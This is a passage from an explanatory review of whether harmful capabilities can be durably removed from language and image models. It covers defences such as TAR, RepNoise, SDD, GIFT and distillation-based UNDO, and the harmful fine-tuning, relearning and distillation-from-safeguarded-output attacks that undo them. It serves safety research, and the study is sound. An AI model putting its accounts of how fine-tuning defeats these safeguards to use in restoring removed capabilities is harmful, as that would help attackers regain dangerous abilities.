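| Copy after the simulated attack | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Model after round 1 | −0.20 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| Copy after the simulated attack | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Model after round 2 | −0.28 | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| Copy after the simulated attack | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

With the defence, one attack step raises the output only to 0.14, compared with 0.57 before. Most of the fact is still there, since *k* has fallen only from 1 to 0.81. The defence has mainly pushed the switch below zero, so an attacker has to undo that first.

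The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens than by maximizing the attacker's error. With the even-spread loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. When they maximized the error instead, it rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly came down again.

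### What TAR withstood

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacked the resulting model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks varied in data, learning rate and the share of weights they changed. The table compares TAR with RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states on hazardous text. Hazardous knowledge is measured by accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and general knowledge by accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects.

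| Subject removed | Method | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
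| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU lost almost all of its effect, while TAR kept most of its own. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A company would be unlikely to release an 8-billion-weight model that had lost a quarter of its margin above guessing on subjects unrelated to weapons.

Averages also make a defence like this look stronger than it is, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works. In biology, nearly all the attacks left the score close to chance, so an average of 35.2% means that a few recovered much more. Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR less reliable against fine-tuning that changes few weights and against some learning rates unlike those used in its training. They expect developers can fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the training loop, and they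 report some success, but the protection then depends on whether the developer has thought of the right attacks.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. The TAR model's score on a ten-point conversation test had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

It is also doubtful that TAR removes anything, since the TAR models that Shone and Dunlap examined seemed to compute the answer and then suppress it. As in the toy model, the training may have made the suppression harder to undo without deleting the underlying capability.

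### Turning harmful text into noise

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, uses no simulated attacker. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try instead to leave an attacker's training with nothing to build on. Their loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{ascent}}$$

$L_{\text{stability}}$ is the error on harmless text, which training keeps low. $L_{\text{ascent}}$ is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it, as in gradient ascent. $L_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much the hidden states on harmful text differ from random noise at each layer. RMU also makes hidden states meaningless, but it pushes those at one chosen layer toward a single fixed vector, whereas RepNoise pushes those at every layer toward random noise.

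The reason for adding noise comes from information theory. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ a hidden state and $Y$ the output computed from it, and let $I$ measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(X;Z) \geq I(X;Y)$$

because the later layers can lose information about the input but cannot create it. Wiping the hidden state therefore wipes the output too. The reverse does not hold, so a method that works only on the output, such as gradient ascent, can leave the hidden states full of usable information.

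Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat by fine-tuning it on harmful questions with compliant answers. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 1. The scores below are for the middle of three learning rates.

| Starting model | Before attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
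| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Network with random weights | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The noise term was clearly responsible for the difference. In the last row, a network that started with random weights, and so had no prior knowledge, scored 0.84 after training on 10,000 examples, higher than the ordinary chat model. Rosati and colleagues explain that it had only learned to mimic the harmful text. The classifier evidently gives high scores to text that looks like a harmful answer, whether or not it would help anyone.

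RepNoise was also harder to train on this material than the random network. A model that only lacked the harmful knowledge should learn it at least as fast as an untrained one, so RepNoise must actively obstruct learning. This could be useful in a safeguard if the obstruction lasts.

The paper reports that the treated model kept its general ability and could still learn harmless tasks, so RepNoise seems to impair ordinary use much less than TAR does. Its protection extends to kinds of harm left out of the defence data, but only if they come from the same distribution as the attacker's data, and an attacker can use data from a different distribution.

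TAR and RepNoise did worse in later tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-examination by Qi and colleagues, who repeated the attacks on both methods with other random seeds, training programs, schedules and data. These fairly ordinary changes overturned conclusions from the original evaluations.

### Models that break under harmful training

A defender can also let the harmful training succeed but try to make the model useless in the process. Self-Degraded Defense, or *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), does this using only ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. The training data pairs about 8,000 harmful instructions in 14 categories with good answers to unrelated questions. The model learns, for instance, to answer a question about violence with instructions for making coffee. A separate program compares the meaning of each question and answer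 and replaces any answer that might be relevant.

The argument for SDD is that fine-tuning a model on harmful answers makes those answers more probable and the model's previous answers less probable. If the previous answers were refusals, the model loses only its refusals. But if they were well-written, sensible answers like those it gives everybody, the training makes good answers less probable in general, and the model should get worse at everything. Chen and colleagues prove that such a loss is possible for a simplified model under certain conditions, but the proof does not establish that a real language model meets those conditions.

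In the test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an automatic judge rated each answer for harm, and the table gives the share of answers that received the highest rating. The comparison included TAR.

| Harmful examples in fine-tuning | Unprotected | TAR | SDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 0% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 0% |

Ten examples were enough to break the TAR model, though a rival team ran this test and it measured refusal, TAR's weaker task. Chen and colleagues point out that SDD's scores of zero don't mean its answers were harmless. Its average harm rating was 2.14 out of 5 before any attack, about twice the unprotected model's 1.06, and 2.57 after 50 examples. SDD's results were more modest on the version of Llama 2 without chat training, where it reduced the share of most harmful answers after 100 examples from 43.3% to 18.1%.

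Harmful fine-tuning degraded the model roughly as planned, lowering its MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above guessing. Harmless fine-tuning instead raised the score slightly, to 49.1%, so SDD seems to do little harm to ordinary users. However, the comparison doesn't include an unprotected model given the same harmful fine-tuning. Some of the 18-point loss might have happened without SDD, since training on a narrow set of bad examples can damage any model.

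SDD's most visible drawback is that a person who asks something dangerous gets an irrelevant answer and no explanation. Chen and colleagues made a variant that first states its refusal and then gives the irrelevant answer, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well as the original. A company that fine-tunes an SDD model on harmful text for a good reason, such as building a content filter, would presumably ruin its copy of the model too.

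### Image generators

Image generators need this protection at least as much, since people fine-tune them all the time on a handful of pictures. An earlier method called IMMA simulates an attacker in the training loop, much as TAR does. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, keep the two-level form but give the inner level a different job:

$$\psi^{I} = \arg\min_{\psi\subset\theta^*} L_{\text{immunize}}(\theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{prior}}(\theta)$$

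GIFT's inner problem adjusts all of the U-Net's weights, $\theta$, to preserve the quality of ordinary images. The outer problem then changes only the cross-attention weights, $\psi$, to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Its loss raises the model's error on the unwanted concept and, following RepNoise, pushes the hidden activations for that concept towards noise. In practice, training alternates between the two kinds of step. It doesn't simulate an attacker's fine-tuning, so GIFT depends on the assumption that noise in the hidden activations will obstruct any later training.

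Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of ten artists, they generated 40 pictures and used half for the defence and half for the attack. With Van Gogh's style, a model treated with ESD produced the style again by step 100 of the attack, even in pictures of cats that were not in the training set. The model treated with IMMA kept producing pure noise. The model treated with GIFT resisted the attack until about step 600, after which it could imitate the training pictures but did not produce a cat in the same style.

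In tests on 26 objects, GIFT generally resisted more than an unprotected model but less than IMMA. Its pictures of harmless subjects stayed close to the original model's, whereas IMMA's got much worse. Abdalla and colleagues deny that the weaker resistance is a drawback and call the method less aggressive. That description is fair, but the method is a compromise, and a developer worried about sexual images of children would probably be more willing to accept worse harmless images for stronger resistance than one worried about imitations of Van Gogh. Even a model that can only imitate its training pictures may be harmful if those pictures show a real person.

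*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a relearning attack, DiMRA, and a removal method designed to withstand it, DiMUM. In the paper's experiments, DiMRA reversed leading fine-tuning-based removal methods, while DiMUM resisted it better and preserved image quality. Because the attack and the defence come from the same paper, the result is little evidence of how well DiMUM would resist attacks designed by others.

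### Starting again with a student

All the defences discussed so far edit a model that contains the capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, argue that this is the basic mistake and that developers should move the wanted behaviour into other weights. A common way to do this is distillation, in which developers train a new model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token.

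They first tested the limits of editing a trained model. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a comparison model on the English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method could produce better behaviour than this. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

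Since all three models behaved alike, the difference must come from their weights. The bilingual model learned to produce the right outputs through a small change that left its knowledge of Korean intact. The fresh student started with no Korean, and the teacher's outputs taught it almost none. This is the clearest evidence that passing a behavioural test, however strict, does not show that a model would be slow to relearn.

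In practice the developer has no perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues made a teacher by ordinary unlearning and distilled it into a fresh student. This worked for three unlearning methods, and in some cases the student resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. But a student can hardly do better than its teacher. The worst case was RMU applied to arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher got only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

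Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, computes

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ holds the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise of the size that developers use to start a new network. With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives 6% of the usual noise. The damaged model then trains as a student of the undamaged one until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's wanted ability, or has gone once through the pretraining data. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden capability and takes longer to repair. For Korean, even $\alpha$ = 0.2 helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the shrinking.

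At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues estimate that it uses 60–80% of the compute needed for that retraining, but they counted training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, running the teacher adds about a third to the compute, which would bring the total to 80–107%. The saving in labels is much more convincing, because the developer has to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data instead of all of it. A company that already plans to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run, as many do, only has to add an unlearning step beforehand.

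UNDO did less well in a more realistic test, which used Gemma 2 2B with $\alpha$ = 0.25 and targeted hazardous biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute UNDO's weaker result to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining had used. They expect a developer with the full data to do better, though nobody has yet shown this at scale.

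At best, distillation also provides less resistance to retraining than is claimed for TAR or RepNoise. It aims to produce a model that never had the capability, and anyone with the right data can teach such a model. But it doesn't have to stop an attacker from recovering knowledge that is still in the weights.

### Training for longer

TAR's simulated attacker stops after 64 steps, but a real attacker can continue. In the toy model with two rounds of defence, the output is 0.14 after one attack step, 0.36 after two, 0.65 after three and 0.90 after four. Without the defence, it reaches 0.90 after two steps. The defence looks excellent against the attack it was trained on, but an attacker who continues needs only two extra steps to reach the same output.

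Zloczower and colleagues tested whether real defences fail in this way. They first surveyed fifteen methods and grouped them by intended effect. Anchoring defences, such as TAR and RepNoise, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while self-destruction defences, such as SDD, are meant to make that learning ruin the model. The researchers then grouped the methods by what the defender's loss protects.

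| What the defender trains for | Methods tested | Methods only surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour survives any small change to the weights or hidden states | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | T-Vaccine, LoX, AntiDote |
| Hidden states on harmful text carry no usable information | None | RepNoise |
| The model has a chosen property after a short simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP | TAR, MLAC, Antibody |
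| Progress on harmful answers damages ordinary ones | SDD | SEAM |

The remaining method, KT-IPA, combines removing information with simulating attacks. Booster and CTRAP both simulate one harmful training step, but they use it for different aims. Booster penalises the progress the step makes, while CTRAP trains the resulting model to answer ordinary requests with an error message.

The six tested defences were each built into four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Each defended model was then fine-tuned on the same 9,000 harmful questions and answers, once at each of three learning rates. That makes 72 runs of 3,375 steps, plus 12 on undefended models. At 21 points in each run, an automatic judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured its general ability.

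All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. The smallest rise was only 0.022, but the average was 0.372 and the largest 0.520. The table shows some individual runs at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness, release → end | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
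| Qwen3, VAA | ends at 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

On Llama 3.1 at that learning rate, all six defences finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. SDD was one of the six. It had allowed no answers with the top harm rating after 100 examples, but it made almost no difference here after three passes through 9,000. Vaccine's run on Llama 2 also favoured the attacker, because the model's general ability rose along with its harmfulness.

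VAA trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights, emphasizing the examples that the model handles worst. It protected Zephyr at every learning rate, but the protected model scored only 0.425 on general ability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the original. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose while general ability collapsed, which would leave an attacker with little of use.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the defender having to move first. The defender must prepare for a limited version of the attack, such as changes within a region around the released weights or a short simulated training run, and cannot enforce the protection after release. The attacker then chooses how long to train, and enough training moves the model out of the protected region. Simulating longer attacks does not solve this, because the attacker can always train for longer than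 the simulation.

The experiment supports this explanation but does not settle it. Each run used one random seed and one set of harmful data, and the experiment did not include TAR or RepNoise. More importantly for capability removal, most of the defences tested protect refusals. The one designed to remove knowledge, SAM-unlearning, had to be adapted to harmful requests in general. Restoring a model's willingness to answer should take less training than restoring knowledge it has lost, so the results may underestimate defences that start from real removal, such as data filtering.

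### How much is delay worth?

Defenders can reply that they aim to make restoring the capability harder, not impossible. Rosati and colleagues define a workable defence as one that forces an attacker to train for more steps than their budget allows. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could train a model without safeguards instead. By that standard, a defence that only delays an attacker can still succeed.

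Whether that reply holds depends on the size of the delay, and the figures so far are discouraging. The longest attack in Zloczower and colleagues' experiment processed at most 13.8 million tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that is about 0.7 exaFLOPs for a model with 8 billion weights. Restoring the largest filtered protein model took at least 20 times as much compute and still cost less than $80. A defence that made the 13.8-million-token attack ten times as long would therefore add perhaps tens of dollars to its cost. In most of the 72 runs the delay was far less than tenfold, because harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training text as in the undefended model.

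Defenders would need to measure how much harder a defence makes an attack, using the best attack that independent testers can find and continuing it until the model is both harmful and capable. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and ability throughout the attack, alongside an undefended model given the same training. For capability removal, the plot should also include a model that never learned the subject. If the defended model takes longer to learn the subject than that model does, the defence adds resistance that filtering the training data cannot.

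A defence that forced attackers to collect new examples would be far more useful than one that only made them train for longer. Good hazardous data is hard to assemble, whereas extra training steps take little effort and can reuse the same examples. Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of training, so their results don't show whether any defence forces attackers to find new data, or how much skill an attacker needs. An expert can try several learning rates and notice when a run has gone wrong, but a beginner may give up after a model starts producing nonsense. Trials in which people of different skill levels try to restore a harmless stand-in capability would show whether the delay stops anyone.

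## What misuse remains possible after a capability is removed?

Even if a developer removed a capability perfectly and nobody could restore it, some misuse would remain possible. Much of the knowledge that helps attackers also helps honest users, so a developer may have to leave it in. A model can combine things it is permitted to produce into something forbidden, and users can supply the missing information themselves or switch to another model. Other safeguards have to cover these cases, although removal can make some of those safeguards more effective.

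### Knowledge with good and bad uses

No removal method can separate good uses from bad ones when both depend on the same fact. A hospital defending its computer network needs to know how attackers break in, and a vaccine laboratory needs to know what makes a virus spread. Better methods help only where the harmful and harmless knowledge differ but lie close together in the model. For example, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) uses questions about harmless science to find the internal directions the model relies on for that knowledge, so that unlearning can avoid them.

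Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on who receives it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues imagine a user who has everything needed to make a toxic molecule except the details of one chemical reaction. Those details may be harmless by themselves and useful to any chemist, so a developer would have no reason to remove them.

Removing too much can create other risks. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. A programmer who relied on such a model could end up with less secure software.

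### When is a restriction worth its cost?

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to weigh these drawbacks by dividing misuse into stages, called the Misuse Chain. Somebody acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Restricting access to capabilities tends to block legitimate uses along with harmful ones, because nobody yet knows what the user will do. A question about how to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security team.

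They therefore consider it warranted to restrict a capability when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large and a targeted restriction is available. Nuclear weapons are their example of weak later measures. Defending against a nuclear attack is so difficult that governments try to limit who can get the weapons in the first place. The third condition concerns what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which in simplified form is

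$$\text{tradeoff} = \frac{\text{harm from misuse}}{\text{value of use}} \times \frac{\text{share of harm prevented}}{\text{share of value lost}}$$

A result above 1 means the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys. (Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition inverts the second fraction, but the version here matches their formula and the rest of their argument.) The invented figures below apply the formula to a broad capability and a narrow one.

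| Invented figures | Harm ÷ value | Harm prevented | Value lost | Tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the ability to write deceptive personal emails | 0.05 | 30% | 20% | 0.075 |
| Remove the ability to predict extremely lethal toxins | 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 3 |
| The same, but most attackers can restore it | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 0.25 |

Spear phishing relies on a broad capability. A criminal sends an email tailored to one person to trick them into revealing sensitive information, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that such an email can look just like ordinary marketing. A language model that couldn't write one would also be bad at much of the writing people use it for.

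Toxin prediction is much narrower. In 2021, two researchers made a drug-discovery program search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A chemical attack could cause severe harm that is hard to limit once the attack has begun, so toxin prediction meets the first two conditions.

Removal may still be the wrong restriction, because drug designers need to predict toxicity to avoid it. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers keep drug-design programs online, block the most toxic results and approve exceptions for researchers who work on countermeasures. This kind of gating can give two users different access, which removal from a single model can't do. A developer could also keep the full model for vetted users and release a reduced one, as the GRAM researchers propose.

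The last row of the table shows why durability matters even to someone who only weighs harms against benefits. A removal that is easy to reverse prevents little misuse, yet honest users still lose the capability. Removal works best for information with a high potential for harm and few honest uses, such as Cooper and colleagues' example of the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. For such information, it protects against anonymous users and thieves, whom vetting cannot reach.

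### Forbidden combinations of permitted things

A developer can remove every picture of child sexual abuse from an image generator's training data and still release a model that can produce such pictures. If the data include ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults, the model may be able to combine the two. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide from the child-safety organisation Thorn, therefore recommends that developers of open-source models try to keep images, videos and audio recordings of children out of training data that contain adult sexual content. It also recommends that models that make people look younger have no adult sexual content in their training data.

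Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow Thorn's recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found no earlier test of whether filtering out children works, so they ran one using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They removed pictures of children from two public datasets, trained image generators on the rest, and asked people to judge whether the results showed a child with glasses.

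The filter itself was a problem. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave 6 million in a dataset with 100 million pictures of them. After filtering, a user needed at most 12 prompts to get the stand-in picture with high probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

so if "high probability" means 95%, about 22% of single attempts succeeded in the worst case for the user. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so filtering did have some effect. But fine-tuning on pictures of children removed nearly all of the protection, and it could reintroduce them even after perfect filtering.

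Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. This counts against Thorn's recommendation to developers of open models. However, Thorn claims only that separation makes misuse harder. Thorn also says separation lowers the risk that an innocent prompt produces an abusive picture, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. It is also uncertain how well results for glasses apply to abuse imagery.

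Filtering out images of children also made the models worse at related subjects. Prompts for "playground" were less likely to produce a playground, and prompts for "woman" or "mother" were less likely to produce a young woman. A developer could instead remove sexual content, which most users of a general-purpose generator would probably miss less. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define and therefore to detect.

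Many other harmful combinations consist entirely of concepts that a developer needs to keep. In *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier erasure methods for neglecting unacceptable pictures made from acceptable concepts. For instance, children and wine are both acceptable subjects, but a picture of a child drinking wine may not be. There are also too many combinations to review one by one, since even 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs. Nie and colleagues add that several different combinations can express the same theme.

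Language models can combine knowledge in a similar way. A model might derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, as Cooper and colleagues note, or attacks on software from basic programming concepts, as Barez and colleagues warn. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly leave out either subject.

An output filter is better suited to this problem because it can check the finished picture or answer. Thorn recommends that closed services check both requests and outputs for abusive material. Removal can make these checks more effective by forcing a user to make more attempts. In a hypothetical service that detects 20% of attempts and bans users at the first detection, a user who needs three attempts avoids detection 51% of the time, but one who needs twelve does so only 7% of the time. Real attempts may not be independent, as this calculation assumes, but a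 removal that is weak by itself can still be useful on a monitored service. This benefit is lost when the model runs on a private computer, where nobody monitors the attempts.

### Information and training material from outside

A model can use knowledge it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did this when they were given abstracts in the prompt. The researchers argue that anyone who can find a paper can also read it, but this is less reassuring if the model has a search tool, because it can then find the paper for the user, compare it with others and explain the difficult parts.

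A provider that runs the search tool can block dangerous sources and check documents before they reach the model. People who run an open-weight model choose their own tools, so they can avoid these checks. After removal, however, their model still depends on what the search finds. The results may lack practical knowledge that nobody has written down clearly, and a model with no background in the subject may be worse at noticing that a source is wrong.

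Training material can also come from another model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, Scale AI and the MATS research programme, reports that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless-looking output from a stronger model can make it better at dangerous tasks. The stronger model's safeguards are designed to stop dangerous requests and answers, and this material contained neither. The finding weakens one of the main reasons to hope that data filtering will hold up against fine-tuning, which is that good hazardous data is expensive to assemble.

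They tested the open models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons and measured how much of the gap to the stronger model the training closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}$$

Here *m* is the score, *W* is the open model before training, *F* is the same model after training, and *S* is the stronger model. If *W*, *F* and *S* scored 1, 2 and 4, training would have closed a third of the gap between *W* and *S*.

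Training on output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 39% of the gap between that model and Llama 3.3 70B, the most improved of four open models. It closed 25% of the gap for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Training the larger Llama on output from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, closed 71% of the same gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Public chemistry textbooks gave little or no improvement, so the stronger model's output contributed something the textbooks didn't.

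Keeping openly dangerous material out of the training data reduced the effect. In a separate comparison, harmless-looking material closed 34% of the gap, compared with 51% for harmful material, so the safeguards prevented about a third of the possible gain. Switching to a newer source model made a larger difference, so the same safeguards may protect less as commercial models improve.

The percentages come from an AI judge that compared written answers, which nobody tested in a laboratory, so they don't measure progress towards a working weapon. The judge agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons. But a single mistake can make a whole chemical procedure useless, and when Kaunismaa and colleagues put deliberate mistakes into good answers, the judge lowered the score for only about half of them.

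The experiment also provides little evidence about how well capability removal would hold up, because the open models had lost their refusals but kept their knowledge. The training may have mostly brought out abilities they already had. A model trained on filtered data might improve less or need more material. Repeating the experiment on such a model would show whether removal lowers the final level of ability or only the starting point.

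Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers of strong models could vet people who get advanced scientific help, or check customers' identities as banks do. Developers of open models could test before release how much their model improves with this kind of training, taking into account that future source models may be stronger. They consider neither measure perfect. The benefit of the training fell quickly when the material came from less closely related fields, so a provider might need to restrict only a narrow area of science. Honest chemists in that area would still have to go through the checks.

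### Switching to another model

A developer can remove a capability only from its own models. Someone who wants the harmful help can switch to another model that offers it, in which case the removal may only have made the first model worse for honest users. Thorn's description of offenders, who use widely shared image generators trained on barely curated data, gives this objection some support. If misuse is already concentrated in a few such models, removing the capability from others will prevent less misuse than their number of users suggests.

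Attackers can switch to another model when a developer removes a harmful capability, so the effect of removal depends on what the alternatives can do. Suppose three public models score 80, 60 and 55 on a test of some harmful skill, and an attacker always uses the best one. Removing the skill from the first model reduces the attacker's best option to 60, while removing it only from the second changes nothing. If two models score 80, the attacker's best option falls to the next score down only if both developers remove the skill. Each could cite the other's model as a reason to do nothing, which supports common rules at least as much as it counts against removal.

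Attackers don't always find the best model or know how to run it. Anderljung and Hazell accept that some people could get around restrictions on toxin prediction by training their own model, but they argue that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is still worthwhile. This argument is most convincing for beginners, who are more likely to use whatever is easily available, and less so for an expert group, which may need only one unrestricted model.

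Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models follow the leading closed ones by less than a year. If so, removing a capability from a leading model may delay access to it by only months, unless the developers of later models remove it too. An attacker can also use one model to improve another. In the example above, even if the developer of the strongest model removed the harmful skill completely, that model's harmless answers could still help someone raise the second model's score above 60.

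Safeguards outside the models work regardless of which model a person uses. Anderljung and Hazell recommend that custom chemical manufacturers screen customers' orders, and they think that for toxins, such measures probably matter more than restrictions on AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many of the ingredients. Thorn asks hosting platforms and search engines to remove models and services built to produce abuse imagery.

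Someone who gets instructions for a chemical weapon from a model still needs physical materials, which gives governments another chance to intervene. An abusive image is complete as soon as a model generates it, so preventing its generation is worth more. However, people can easily switch to another model here too, because they already have copies of capable image generators whose developers removed very little.

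## What has happened to models released with and without removal?

Laboratory tests can measure how a filter changes a model, but not how millions of people will use the model once they can download it. Stable Diffusion is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because its developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for one version but not the previous one. People made far fewer sexual variants of the filtered version, though the filter explains only part of the difference. No language model offers a similar comparison. The best public evidence for language models is a test that OpenAI ran on its own model before releasing it.

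### Stable Diffusion with and without a filter

Stability AI released the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion between August and October 2022. It had trained them on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. For version 2.0, released that November, the company used a filter from LAION, the group behind the collection, to remove adult content. The next major version, SDXL, followed in July 2023. Its technical report gives no details about sexual content in the training data.

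In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked at what people had made with each version on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models fine-tuned to produce sexual content. They counted the fine-tuned variants tagged as sexual and searched for pictures with the words "nsfw" (not safe for work), "nude" and "naked". The number of other variants in the table is calculated from their ratios.

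| Version | Sexual variants | Other variants | Ratio | Search hits for sexual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (weakly filtered data) | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 0.49 | over 179,345 |
| 2.x (filtered data) | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL (data not disclosed) | 19,015 | about 27,600 | 0.69 | over 300,000 |

Civitai displays at most 100,000 hits for a search, so the true picture counts for 1.x and SDXL are probably much higher.

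The raw counts overstate the filter's effect. 2.x has 99.5% fewer sexual variants than 1.x, but it also has about 99% fewer variants of every other kind, because few people used it for anything. The ratio corrects for this. If people had made sexual variants of 2.x at the same rate as for 1.x, there would be about 456 of them. There are 186, about 59% fewer, and the low popularity of 2.x does not explain that difference.

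That figure may understate the filter's effect, since some people seem to have given up on 2.x because of it. One Reddit post that Kamachee and colleagues quote says the community "abandoned" 2.x "because it can not generate any NSFW content". People who left for that reason also stopped making landscapes with 2.x, which lowers both counts and may leave the ratio unchanged.

### Was the filter responsible?

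Kamachee and colleagues describe a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use, but accept that changes in the model's design or the community's preferences may also have contributed.

Poor image quality in general would put off all users about equally, so it should have little effect on the ratio. A model that was bad only at drawing people would affect it more, because sexual pictures need people and landscapes don't. Version 2.0 may have had this problem, since a user in another Reddit post complains that it was poor at celebrities and artists as well as sexual content. There is no obvious reason a filter for adult content would affect artists' styles, so something else about the model had probably changed too. The filter may also have discarded harmless pictures of people, in which case some of the reduction was a side effect of making the model worse at drawing people.

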